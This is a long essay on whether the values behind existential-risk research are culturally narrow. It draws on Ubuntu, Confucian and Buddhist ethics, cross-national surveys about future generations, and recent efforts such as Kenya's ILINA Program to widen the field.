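
In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp call the field's original outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They argue that researchers who use Bostrom's definition of existential risk also adopt these values. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom counted it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches "technological maturity", meaning close to the highest possible level of "economic productivity and control over nature". A researcher who adopts this definition has taken a position on what the future is for before studying any particular risk.

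Cremer and Kemp make three separate complaints about the approach, and each needs its own evidence. They say that few people share its values. In a survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the wider family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. But no other theory came close to a majority either, and about 26% chose deontology, its main rival. Their evidence on transhumanism is a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of whom were men. This tells us who joined the association, not how many other people would agree with it, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody has asked the wider population. (Researchers have surveyed the public in several countries on related questions about the future.)

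They also call the field undemocratic. They use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would not be likely to produce. They argue that the field's researchers fit this definition, since several billionaires fund them and their ideas have reached a report by the United Nations Secretary-General. This complaint is about power, so it could be fair even if the researchers' values were correct. However, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) point out in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that people who don't exist yet can't vote or buy anything, so even a perfectly representative assembly might neglect them.

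Cremer and Kemp's last complaint is that the approach is mistaken, and they say its unpopularity can't show this. They think multiplying values by probabilities is a poor way to decide under deep uncertainty, and that nobody has yet made a strong non-utilitarian case for strong longtermism. They would separate the study of what might kill people from the ethics of extinction, so that a Buddhist and a utilitarian could work on the same model of a volcanic winter without agreeing on why it matters.

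Bostrom's calculation does not depend on transhumanism, because he left enhanced and digital people out of his figure of 10<sup>16</sup>. It may not depend on utilitarianism either. Schmidt and Barrett explain that longtermists only need people to have a weighty duty to do good, which can exist alongside other duties. Deciding whether the calculation depends on one culture's ethics therefore requires examining each premise separately.

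### Ubuntu

*Ubuntu* means "humanness" in the Nguni languages of southern Africa. Philosophers also use the word for an ethic they often sum up with the saying "a person is a person through other persons". One of the most developed versions comes from Thaddeus Metz, an American who moved to South Africa in 1999 and teaches in Pretoria. *A Relational Moral Theory* (Metz, 2022) argues that people act rightly when they respect others' capacity for communal relationships, which combine sharing a way of life with others and caring about how well their lives go. On this view, a man who cheats his neighbour out of her land does wrong because of how he treats her, even if he farms it better and the village ends up with more food.

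Metz rejects the idea that morality is basically about producing well-being, which he calls "Neither Master nor Slave". On his account, a being matters morally if it can be part of a communal relationship. Someone born in 2200 will have that capacity, so we can wrong her by poisoning her water. Someone who never exists has no capacities, and it is hard to see how we could fail to respect her. Metz would therefore probably reject the premise that every life that never begins is a loss, and his account has no total of well-being for the 10<sup>16</sup> lives to increase. He would still have a strong reason to prevent extinction, because almost any way of causing it would kill eight billion people who can form such relationships and end all the relationships they have.

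Rudolph Nyamudo, a philosopher at the University of South Africa, gives unborn people a larger role. In *Moral Duties Towards Future Generations* (2026), he argues that they have the same dignity as the living. One of his reasons is that they belong to the community, because communities create new members. Another is that they already influence what the living do, as when expectant parents choose names and put clothes aside. This reasoning works well for the next few generations but is less convincing for people a million years away, whom nobody is preparing for. It also doesn't obviously cover people who will never be born.

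Nyamudo then asks what a government should do if it has saved gold for future generations and a storm destroys its citizens' homes. He says it should spend the gold. He gives the unborn equal dignity, but he doesn't let a probable harm to them outweigh the certain harm that the stranded citizens face now. He adds that the government can save more gold later, with the help of the people it rescues, and that there will be no future people unless living ones have children.

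But his reasons don't transfer easily to extinction. Gold can be replaced, but extinction would leave nobody to replace humanity. If future people depend on the living, keeping the living alive is the most important thing anyone can do for both. Nyamudo also insists that African governments shouldn't put off planning for later generations until they have solved poverty, since even the United States hasn't solved it.

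African philosophers and others who work on African ethics disagree about much of this. Metz says there is "no single African ethic". He gives ancestors no essential role in his theory because he wants people who don't believe in them to be able to accept it. Mofolo, in *Africanity of Thaddeus Metz’s Relational Moral Theory*, asks whether a theory without religion or metaphysics still counts as African. Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, argues that Metz relies on metaphysics anyway when he derives people's moral status from their capacities. Because ancestors have no essential role in Metz's theory, it lacks one reason for preventing human extinction. If the dead live on only while their descendants remember them, as John Mbiti described, extinction would destroy the ancestors too.

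One moral argument even favors letting humanity die out. The South African philosopher David Benatar holds that people do so much harm to one another, to animals and to the environment that creating more of them is usually wrong. Lougheed claims in *African Communitarianism and the Misanthropic Argument for Anti-Natalism* that African communitarians ought to agree, although he admits that this is "highly surprising" given how much African traditions value having children. If everyone followed this advice, there would soon be no humans. Torres (2020) suggests in *Can anti-natalists oppose human extinction* that a last generation could prevent this by using life-extending technology to live indefinitely. Until that technology exists, anyone who opposes all procreation has to accept extinction in practice.

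### Mencius and the family line

The Confucian philosopher Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BCE, said there are three ways to be a bad son or daughter, and the worst is to have no descendants. In this view, a family line runs from its ancestors through the living to people not yet born. Someone who lets it end leaves nobody to perform the rites for the ancestors.

Mencius also thought that concern for others should come in degrees. In his view, a good person loves their parents, is humane towards people in general and is careful with other living things. He mocked the idea that anyone loves a neighbour's baby as much as a brother's. So he would reject the premise that everyone counts the same however distant they are. He would probably also reject adding up lives, since what matters in a family line is that it continues, and one surviving grandchild can continue it as well as twenty.

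Extinction would still be a disaster on this view, because it would end every family line. Mencius also extended concern beyond relatives. In his most famous example, anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, without first asking whose child it was.

*A Sino‐African perspective and the morality of procreation* (Cordeiro‐Rodrigues, Sun and colleagues, 2024) combines Confucian and African ideas to argue that people sometimes have a duty to have children, because they owe their elders care and something in return for what they received. This gives a reason to object even to an extinction in which everybody freely decides to stop having children, since the last generation would grow old with no one to look after them. But the objection would weaken if machines could provide that care, and it would not cover the loss of the trillions of people who might have lived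 later.

Confucians have disagreed about the family too. Kang Youwei, a reformer who died in 1927, drew on a Confucian ideal of "great unity" to imagine a world without nations or families, where public institutions would raise children. Mencius's main opponents were also Chinese. They were the followers of Mozi, a thinker of the fifth century BCE, and they argued for impartial concern and judged policies by their results. They wanted a large population, among other results. Mozi opposed the custom of mourning one's parents for three years partly because it kept husbands and wives apart and so lowered the number of births. Of the thinkers discussed here, he comes closest to Bostrom in wanting more people to exist, though he didn't multiply numbers of people by probabilities.

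### Śāntideva on suffering

Śāntideva, the eighth-century monk who argued for impartiality about suffering, accepts more of Bostrom's premises than Metz or Mencius does. He makes no exception for distance in time. He also seems willing to add lives together, since he wrote that a compassionate person should accept one person's suffering if it ends the suffering of many.

Śāntideva differs from Bostrom, who treats a happy life that never begins as a loss. Śāntideva asks us to remove suffering, and a person who never exists doesn't suffer. But if suffering is what matters, a painless end to all life would seem to be a good thing. Western philosophers know this problem from a 1958 article by R. N. Smart, who pointed out that anyone who wanted only to minimise suffering would have to approve of a ruler who destroyed the human race instantly and painlessly.

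Buddhists traditionally answer that killing everybody would not end suffering, because the dead would be reborn somewhere else. It would also be a terrible act for whoever did it. Worse, it would take away a rare opportunity from beings on Earth, since Buddhists regard a human life as the best chance to become free of suffering altogether. Śāntideva repeats an old comparison in which being born human is about as unlikely as a turtle in a vast ocean happening to surface with its head through a floating ring.

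This answer depends heavily on rebirth. Some modern Buddhists, such as the British writer Stephen Batchelor, don't rely on rebirth, so they need a different reason to oppose a painless extinction. They could appeal to the rule against killing, or say that compassion for people includes wanting them to live. Scholars also disagree about what kind of theory Buddhist ethics is. Charles Goodman reads Śāntideva as a consequentialist, while Damien Keown thinks Buddhist ethics is mainly about virtue, which would mean it was never intended for adding up happiness and suffering.

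| | Ubuntu ethics | Mencius | Śāntideva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a life that never begins a loss? | Probably not | Only if the family line ends | No, though a human birth is a rare chance |
| Do people count equally at any time? | In dignity, but urgent need comes first | No, close relatives come first | Yes |
| Do lives add up without limit? | No | Probably not | Suffering seems to |
| Do tiny probabilities count in full? | Not against certain harm to the living | Not discussed | Not discussed |
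| Is there still a reason to prevent extinction? | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially if there is rebirth |

### Western critics of the same premises

Western philosophers have attacked each of these premises too. Jan Narveson and Johann Frick defend the view that we have reason to make existing people happy but no comparable reason to create happy people. Bradley Monton thinks we should ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Richard Pettigrew argues that a very risk-averse person might prefer extinction, because a long future could be full of misery. Chiara Cordelli's work on reparations suggests that repairing past injustice may take priority over promoting distant well-being. Thorstad lists most of these objections alongside his own.

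Mencius's graded concern can't defeat the calculation by itself, as one of these debates shows. Andreas Mogensen has proposed that we may care less about later generations because they are less closely related to us, as great-grandchildren are less closely related to a person than grandchildren are. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, replies that no descendant can be less related to us than a stranger alive today, and we ought to care considerably about strangers. A quadrillion strangers would still outweigh almost anything. The same applies to Mencius and the child at the well. If he gives each stranger any weight and adds up those weights, the 10<sup>16</sup> will dominate the sum. To resist, he has to refuse to add, or refuse to count people who may never exist.

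Riedener, who works in the Western tradition, gives his reasons for caring less about people in the far future than about strangers today. He argues that we can't properly value things we don't understand, and that we have no idea what will make life good in a million years. His example is "schmusic", a performance with moving magnets for an audience that can sense magnetic fields. He also thinks that helping people through a long chain of accidents adds less meaning to our lives than helping them directly, just as a sperm donor gets less meaning from a child's happy life than the mother who brought her up. He still believes we should probably do much more for the far future than we do now.

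Most of Bostrom's premises have Western opponents, and at least two have Asian supporters (Śāntideva on time and Mozi on population), so it would be a mistake to call them "Western values". Abe, Fritsch and Wenning (2024), in their *Introduction* to an anthology on justice between generations, warn that differences within a culture are often greater than differences between cultures. The full set of premises belongs to one school of thought, which happens to be strong in a few English-speaking universities. But a school can dominate a small field as thoroughly as a culture can, and introductions to the field would be more honest if they identified the premises that most philosophers dispute.

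### Reasons that don't need the calculation

Toby Ord anticipated much of this in *The Precipice* (2020), which argues that people have several reasons to prevent extinction besides the value of the future. One is that our ancestors built up and protected what we have, which creates a duty that Slate Star Codex's review of the book describes as "paying it forward". Ord also thinks a civilisation that gambles with its own survival shows a lack of virtue, and he compares humanity to an adolescent without enough patience or self-control. If there is no other intelligent life, humans may also be the only beings who can understand the universe or act morally in it.

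The duty to the past is very close to the African and Confucian accounts, although Ord introduces it through Edmund Burke. His argument from virtue should also appeal to philosophers who describe *ubuntu* as a character people achieve through how they treat others, but those philosophers usually have individuals in mind, and it isn't clear that a whole species can be imprudent. The argument from cosmic significance is harder to share across cultures, because Buddhists have traditionally believed in countless inhabited worlds and so have little reason to think morality would disappear from the universe along with humanity.

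Cremer and Kemp reply that these grounds explain why people should worry about extinction but don't support strong longtermism. They seem to be right. A debt to our ancestors doesn't double when the number of our possible descendants doubles, so someone who wants to prevent extinction out of gratitude has no reason to think preventing it is millions of times more important than everything else.

The case for reducing existential risk may not depend on giving moral weight to future people. To someone who cares only about the roughly eight billion people alive today, Bostrom's reduction of 1 in 100 million is worth 80 lives. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has estimated that malaria nets save a life for about $5,000. At that price, the reduction is worth $400,000 to this person, but $500 billion to someone who accepts Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives, which includes future people. A reduction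 of a full percentage point would save 80 million present lives on average, so it would be worth $400 billion even to someone who gave no weight to future people. Anyone who believes that the risk is as high as Ord does, and that we can lower it noticeably, can skip the argument about unborn people.

People can support the same policy for different reasons, which political philosophers, following John Rawls, call an overlapping consensus. Abe and colleagues want climate agreements to rest on such a consensus because they think agreements based purely on self-interest collapse sooner. Preventing extinction also comes close to being justifiable to everyone in this way, since Metz, Mencius and Śāntideva can each support it from premises they already hold. However, they represent only three traditions, and Benatar and Lougheed show that a careful philosopher can reach the opposite conclusion.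 The overlap is still wide enough to cover asteroid defence, fewer nuclear weapons and better control of dangerous pathogens.

A shorter horizon would widen the overlap further. Schmidt and Barrett distinguish "full" longtermism, which looks ahead millions or billions of years, from a "medium" version that covers the next few thousand. A government office representing future generations, for example, could improve people's lives on the medium timescale without anyone deciding whether 10<sup>16</sup> possible people count. An Akan elder who wants to hand over the land in good condition might well support such an office.

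### Where the agreement stops

The overlap ends when preventing extinction and filling the future with people require different actions, as with space settlement. On Cremer and Kemp's reading of Bostrom's definition, a failure to spread beyond Earth is an existential risk, even if everyone lives well here for a billion years. Metz would presumably say this failure wrongs nobody. Mencius's family lines could continue on one planet. A Buddhist might see some point in settling other planets, because more human births would give more beings a chance at liberation, but would have no reason to hurry if those beings will keep being reborn. All of them could support one small colony as insurance against a disaster on Earth, but they would be unlikely to support spending a large part of the world's income on filling the galaxy.

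They would also disagree about what people who are poor now should give up. An opinion article in Daily Maverick, a South African news site, contrasts a more extreme version of Bostrom's calculation with poverty, conflict and climate change in Africa. It also quotes a line that Greaves and MacAskill later deleted from a paper, which said that we can often "simply ignore" the effects of actions over the first hundred or even thousand years when evaluating them. They meant that effects in the distant future would usually decide which action was best, but a reader in Johannesburg could reasonably wonder which people would be ignored in the meantime.

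Suppose a government in southern Africa has $5 million. It can buy malaria nets and save about 1,000 people, or join an international project and lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million. Bostrom's calculation favours the project by 100 million lives to 1,000. Someone who counts only the living would buy the nets, because the project could be expected to save only 80 living people. Nyamudo would buy them too. He would probably do so even if the project were a hundred times more effective and could be expected to save 8,000 living people, because the people with malaria are in danger now and the others may never be. He would then disagree with both Bostrom and the person who counts only the living, who would choose the project.

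This conflict is strongest when poor people have to pay for the project. If the United States paid for it out of its defence budget, the African government could still buy the nets. Nyamudo's argument would give his government no reason to object, although Americans who sleep on the street might have a reason to.

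## What do people in different countries value about the future?

Rudolph Nyamudo and Nick Bostrom would advise a government differently on what to do with $5 million, but we can't tell from their arguments how many people would agree with either of them. Psychologists, lawyers and political scientists have asked the public some related questions. The results help show whether the field's values are universal in acceptance, meaning that people everywhere hold them.

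### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

Derek Parfit expected most people to reject his view that the step from 99% of humanity dying to everyone dying matters most. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this by asking people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible.

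Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers then asked this group which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The first difference involves four times as many deaths, so anyone who only counts deaths should choose it. Those who care more about humanity's long-term future should choose the second, because only extinction rules out a recovery.

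The participants were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students at Oxford. The researchers also recruited 71 people, mainly through effective altruist channels, who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Some participants read versions in which the catastrophe killed zebras or made people sterile. Others read a reminder that survivors could have a long future, or a description of a future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the percentage who judged the gap between 80% and 100% to be greater.

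| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The top row supports Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the field's values are unusual, although people who have already made extinction their main cause were likely to differ from other people anyway. In a separate sample of 183 members of the American public, 78% still called extinction bad.

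Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims and forget the long-term consequences, so the answers may not be their considered views. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to agree with Parfit. But the researchers only tested a reminder of the long-term consequences. A reminder of people who are poor or ill today might have had the opposite effect. In the utopian version, participants were also told that the future would be happy, which nobody can promise in real life.

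### The United States and China

Most of the field's authors work in Britain and the United States. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans and 143 people in China whether human extinction would be good or bad, and the two groups gave very similar answers. About 69% of the Americans and 70% of the Chinese participants said it would be bad, while 7% and 9% said it would be good. The rest said neither.

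The median American participant put the chance of extinction at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. For extinction to become society's very highest priority, the median American said its chance would have to be 30%, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. Neither difference was statistically significant in these small samples. The comparison is also imperfect because the Americans estimated the risk over the next 100 years and the Chinese over "this century", which had about 77 years left. The researchers excluded 59 of their 202 Chinese recruits for failing an attention check, compared with 13 of 198 Americans.

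People's stated priorities can depend heavily on how researchers ask about them. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Another American sample ranked it against seven other issues, and on average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Yet Americans surveyed earlier by Schubert and colleagues rated funding for it, on average, as more important than funding for areas such as education and health care. Since results can vary this much within one country, a modest difference between countries may also be due to the questions.

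Coleman's team also tried to change people's minds. They judged answers against expected value theory, the method behind Bostrom's calculation. In one experiment, Americans first considered a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median probability at which they would make extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but they didn't give extinction any more priority over issues such as healthcare. In another, a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value didn't change priorities either. The participants may have failed to apply the lesson, or they may have had other values. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't closely examine how much people prefer to relieve present suffering.

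### Support for future generations

Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) ran 13 studies with 161,633 participants and found that a sense of responsibility to future generations was common across countries and demographic groups. An earlier version by Syropoulos, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2023) gives the number of countries as 35. The sample is very broad, but the research was about motivating people to act on climate change, and people can feel responsible for their grandchildren's climate without caring much about what happens a million years from now.

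*Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Martínez and Winter, 2022) reports surveys of more than 1,000 American adults and more than 500 legal academics. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the law protects various groups, including people in the far future, and how much it should. Both samples wanted people in the far future to have roughly two and a half to three times the protection they thought the law gives such people now. That is about as much as participants thought living people have. It doesn't necessarily mean they favored equal protection, since they may also have wanted more for living people. About 75% of the academics thought the law could predictably influence the world at least 100 years from now, but only 41% thought so for 1,000 years.

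The academic survey had "global" in its title, but its 516 participants came from English-speaking universities in common-law countries, according to *Paper summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (Martínez and Winter, 2023) described support for such protection as independent of "gender, culture, and politics". Martínez and Winter later called it an open question whether other cultures agreed, and surveyed 2,938 people in Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

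*Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025) reports wide support for more legal protection of future generations and for giving at least some future people legal standing. In some lawmaking scenarios, participants put future people's interests ahead of those of people alive today. This is much better evidence than the earlier surveys, but every country studied except South Africa belongs to the OECD, and neither China nor India was included.

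Caring about future people doesn't always lead to support for policies that would help them. Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, in *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?*, surveyed representative samples in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China. Most people said they cared about future generations and would accept a lower standard of living so that those generations could live better. But according to the description of the Spanish data, *How Much Do People Value Future Generations?*, not everyone who cared supported public action. Some may doubt that it would work.

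### Where countries differ

*Potential Institutions for Future Generations* (Fairbrother, 2024) surveyed people in Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria, Sweden and the United States about ten ways to represent future generations. A publicly funded council of experts was the most popular option in every country except the United States, where it came fourth. Lowering the voting age to 15 and making future generations pay for policies that benefit them were the two least popular options in all six countries.

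The countries differed more on punishment and on who supported the proposals. A right to sue the government on behalf of future generations ranked second or third in four countries but was less popular in the United States and particularly in Sweden. Fairbrother suggests that people who distrust their politicians may look to the courts instead. Younger people were more supportive of the proposals in Italy, Sweden and the United States, while older people were more supportive in India and Nigeria. Support was stronger on the left in Sweden and on the right in the United States.

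One proposal would have the World Bank and similar agencies favour projects with greater long-term benefits, even if this took some attention away from immediate problems. It was not among the proposals that were popular overall, but it wasn't among the bottom two in any country either. Fairbrother also showed people one of four messages, including a reminder of the sacrifices earlier generations had made and a claim that long-term decisions could reduce catastrophic risks. None of the messages had a detectable effect on support. This is mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes that gratitude to earlier generations will persuade people when numerical arguments don't, though a short message is a weak test.

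*Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice* (Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,619 people, about 500 each in China, France, India, Japan, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Participants rated 12 moral principles from 0 to 6. The researchers sorted the principles into "survival justice" (avoiding harm and preserving the world) and "distributive justice" (sharing fairly between generations). Support for survival justice was high in all seven countries. Support for distributive justice was also strong in the emerging economies but weaker in the richer countries, most notably Japan.

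This fits the idea that people from different traditions can agree on preventing disaster while disagreeing about what else they owe the future. However, the two groups of principles are tentative. Participants tended to rate almost everything as good, and no stable grouping appeared when the researchers analysed all of them together. The researchers based the groups partly on a map of how similar the seven countries' average answers were, which had only seven points. Japan and India were at opposite ends of one axis, and China was on the same side of the other axis as France and the United States, so there was no common Asian position.

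Participants also said which principles would persuade them to accept higher taxes to deal with climate change or public debt, or a ban on developing risky technologies such as some kinds of AI. They found the survival principles persuasive in all three cases. But Hiromitsu and colleagues warn that people who support a principle may still reject the tax or the ban.

### AI harms in the news

Newspapers offer another way to compare countries' concerns. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find the 16,312 that described harms and sort those harms into categories.

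About 51% of these articles mentioned harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 33% mentioned violations of laws or rights. Only 7% mentioned existential risks, such as humans losing control of AI. That share was 9% in Europe and the Middle East, 6.7% in North America, and lowest in Africa. African outlets mentioned societal harms most often, in 56% of articles. This is consistent with Liz Orembo's view that the AI safety agenda misses what matters most in African countries.

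But the articles collected were spread very unevenly across regions. The United States supplied 43% of them, and the four African countries (Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda) together supplied 4%. Israel supplied 92% of the Middle Eastern articles, and no articles came from Latin America.

The published instructions to the language model define "existential threats" as risks from unequal access to AI, which looks like a copying error. In a test on harms that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model still found 95% of those they considered existential. But the researchers had put a quarter of the harms it called existential in other categories, so the true share of existential risks may be somewhat below 7%.

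Even a perfect count would not measure public opinion. Editors favour stories that are recent, dramatic or cheap to run, and a paper in Nairobi may reprint a news agency's report from San Francisco. English-language papers in India reach a fairly small and educated part of the population. The outlets' politics matter too. In Australia and New Zealand, 23% of the articles from right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks, far above the average for any region. Allaham and colleagues point out that coverage can influence what people worry about, but readers may also ignore it or worry about things no newspaper has covered.

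### Who answers, and what they understand

Most of these surveys reached only people who use the internet. Hiromitsu's participants in the emerging economies were younger and more urban than the general population, and Fairbrother says his samples were "not fully representative". Researchers can adjust for age and place of residence, as Hiromitsu's team did, but they can't work out what a farmer without internet access would have said. A graduate in Mumbai may have more in common with a graduate in Chicago than with that farmer. If so, online surveys make countries look more alike than they are.

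Translation is harder to check. A common Chinese phrase for future generations, *zisun houdai*, literally mentions children and grandchildren, so it may bring one's own family to mind more than the English phrase does. One Japanese word for the end of humanity, *metsubō*, also describes the fall of a dynasty. Coleman's team had a professional translate their survey into Mandarin and a native speaker review it. That should catch mistakes, but even the best translation of a word can suggest something different from the original. In one of their American studies, the team defined extinction as meaning that "no human being will ever live anymore". The definition would be especially useful where many people expect a new world to follow the end of this one.

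Fairbrother's survey was available in English, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. Nigerians therefore had to answer in English, which left out people who can read only Hausa or Yoruba.

The questions in these studies often come from one theory. Schubert takes three outcomes from Parfit and asks people which of the two gaps between them is larger. Someone who objects to extinction mainly because nobody would be left to honour the dead can't express that by choosing a gap. Coleman uses expected value as the standard. Hiromitsu's team drew their principles from Western political philosophy and added some from moral psychology because they worried that the philosophy would miss other traditions. They did at least invite people to explain their choices in their own words.

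### What a majority could show

If a survey overcame these problems and found that most people in every country ranked extinction below healthcare, the field couldn't claim to speak for what humanity already believes. That finding wouldn't refute Parfit, who knew he was in the minority and thought he had good reasons. A large majority on his side wouldn't prove him right either, because people can share a mistake, especially about something they have hardly thought about.

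Agreement can still count as evidence. If people with different religions and ways of life thought carefully and reached the same conclusion independently, that conclusion would be less likely to rest on one culture's assumptions. A single answer in an online survey is much weaker evidence, though existing survey results make it hard to argue that only Westerners care about future generations.

Public support also matters for legitimacy, even when a policy is right, because governments spend other people's money. Martinez and Winter call their findings a "democratic mandate", but they asked respondents how much the law should protect future people without telling them what that protection would cost. A survey that had people in Lagos and Leeds divide a fixed budget between malaria nets and pandemic prevention would be better evidence of a mandate.

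## What has been done to widen the field, and has it worked?

Surveying people in Lagos about extinction doesn't give them any say in what researchers study, and some people in the field have tried to change that. In May 2023 two leading institutes, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), held a four-day workshop on how to bring more approaches into the field. Eighteen participants then signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*.

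### Two statements

The signatories give four reasons for wanting more methods, moral views and definitions of existential risk. Evidence about unprecedented disasters is too thin to show which approach is best, so the field should use several. People who disagree may reach ideas that none of them would have had alone. Reducing risk takes political coalitions, which are easier to build among people with different commitments. Nobody can be certain which moral theory is right.

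They admit that global inequality keeps many important voices out of the field. They also want the power to support research to be spread across the community "rather than allocated by a few actors and funders". They accept that this would cause more conflict and require the most influential people to give up some power.

At most one of the 18 signatories names an institution in the Global South. Mónica Ulloa Ruiz names Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a group that works in Latin America and Spain. Fifteen others name universities, institutes or charities based in Europe or the United States, and two name no institution. An affiliation doesn't show where someone grew up, and the list mainly reflects who attended the workshop, since only attendees signed.

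In March 2024 CSER (2024) published a second text, *Essential Principles for Long-Term Survival*, which lists 27 names without affiliations. It goes further than the first on public involvement. It states that everyone "must have a say" in how society responds to a threat, and that people harmed by earlier policies have "special expertise". It also cites academics who wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions would starve, and others who warned that humanity was degenerating. The campaigns that followed did great harm to people judged unfit to decide whether to have children.

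The text never uses the word "eugenics", but this is the history that Tyler Austin Harper accused Thomas Moynihan of leaving out. Moynihan signed the text, as did Toby Ord and Luke Kemp, who disagree about much of the field's approach, and the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, one of the field's main donors. The principles don't discuss who controls funding, which was the most concrete demand in the 2023 statement, or explain how everyone would get a say. Only three people signed both texts.

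### The argument under the 2023 statement

When the 2023 statement appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Quinn dismissed it as words that people applaud without learning anything. He wanted it to list which views deserved more attention and which unpopular ones should stay unpopular.

Another commenter, John, argued that taking "differences are a strength" literally would mean recruiting homophobes, Trump supporters and people who want China to invade Taiwan. Some of those views are popular outside the West, so a call for "non-Western perspectives" can't include only the ones its authors like. He suspected that they really wanted diversity of identity and more left-wing environmentalism. He estimated that effective altruism makes up less than 1% of movements that try to do good, so making it resemble the others would reduce the variety of views in the world.

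Gideon Futerman, the statement's main author, replied that it was about an academic field rather than effective altruism, and that the signatories held many different views. He had kept it vague on purpose, to start a discussion that people with different aims could join. He agreed that the community would have to exclude some people, including racists, and thought it could work out the limits as it grew. When someone asked how to attract conservatives, he suggested a political philosophy of existential risk based on Edmund Burke's ideas.

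John was right that the statement needs a criterion, and Futerman more or less conceded this. The statement's first reason could supply one. If the evidence can't rule out an approach and hardly anyone is working on it, the approach deserves some funding, whatever its supporters' politics or nationality. Futerman's own examples fit this test. He wanted more research on vulnerability and on how crises spread between systems. He also guessed that a community that discussed geoengineering and AI together would have explored a pause in AI development much earlier, which is a specific example of what the field may have missed.

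A third commenter, who seemed to know CSER well, pointed out that some critics of the mainstream are louder than others. The commenter said the more activist critics at CSER had crowded out the rest, so outsiders mistook their views for the whole centre's. Futerman agreed that this was a risk, described himself as "clearly quite loud" and hoped that spreading power over funding would help. Open debate in English could make the problem worse for researchers who already avoid giving talks in English.

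In the discussion, one commenter feared that funders who also selected for background would get less of other things they wanted, such as clear writing or mathematical ability. Futerman proposed a lottery among all proposals above a certain standard, and more fellowships in poorer countries, where costs are lower. A commenter who wanted to do longtermist organising in Nigeria agreed with the statement but couldn't see how it would lead to action. He complained that the price of a $2,200 coffee table could have paid for his work.

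### The ILINA Program

The ILINA Program in Kenya trains African researchers to work on catastrophic risks from AI. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, lectures at a law school in Nairobi and is a doctoral student at Cambridge. According to CSER's *Cecil Abungu*, his research includes traditional African thought on the long-term future.

ILINA chooses its own research questions, though many of them come from others. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* lists six suggested topics for applicants. The first is anything on a list of ideas by Markus Anderljung, an AI governance researcher in Britain. Two concern the Global South specifically: how its governments could influence the development of AI, and how to make those governments more concerned about existential risk. The second of these is about spreading the field's existing priorities. Paulin Hountondji might have called that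 extraversion, though the applicants may simply agree with those priorities.

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026), by ILINA researchers, does change the question. It argues that developers test AI systems mainly in Western settings and could miss ways the same systems could cause disaster where electricity, hospitals and government are more fragile. The paper begins with how much damage counts as severe.

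| Standard | Deaths or serious injuries | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California's 2025 AI law | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York's AI law | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands | 5% of a country's GDP |

Kenya's economy produces roughly $130 billion a year, so an AI failure could wipe out a full year's output without reaching the companies' economic threshold. The new standard, 5% of GDP, lowers the threshold for Kenya to about $6.5 billion. This is less of an improvement on the two American laws, which already set a figure below $6.5 billion. The standard is also much looser for the United States, where 5% of GDP is about $1.5 trillion. Deaths or injuries alone can also make a harm count as severe, but that threshold stays in the thousands however small the country.

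Ireri and colleagues analyse risk as a combination of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, as disaster researchers do. They count a risk as severe only if advanced AI is necessary to magnify an existing danger and the harm comes too fast for people to cope. This seems to leave out the slow weakening of human oversight that worries Anthonio Oladimeji in Nigeria. They then look for ways an AI system might develop harmful goals only in Africa. They conclude that there probably aren't any, and that African conditions are more likely to reveal faults the system has everywhere, because they differ from the conditions it was trained on. Their conclusion that this danger is mostly universal is more credible because they had an interest in finding African exceptions. But the paper only proposes tests and doesn't report any results.

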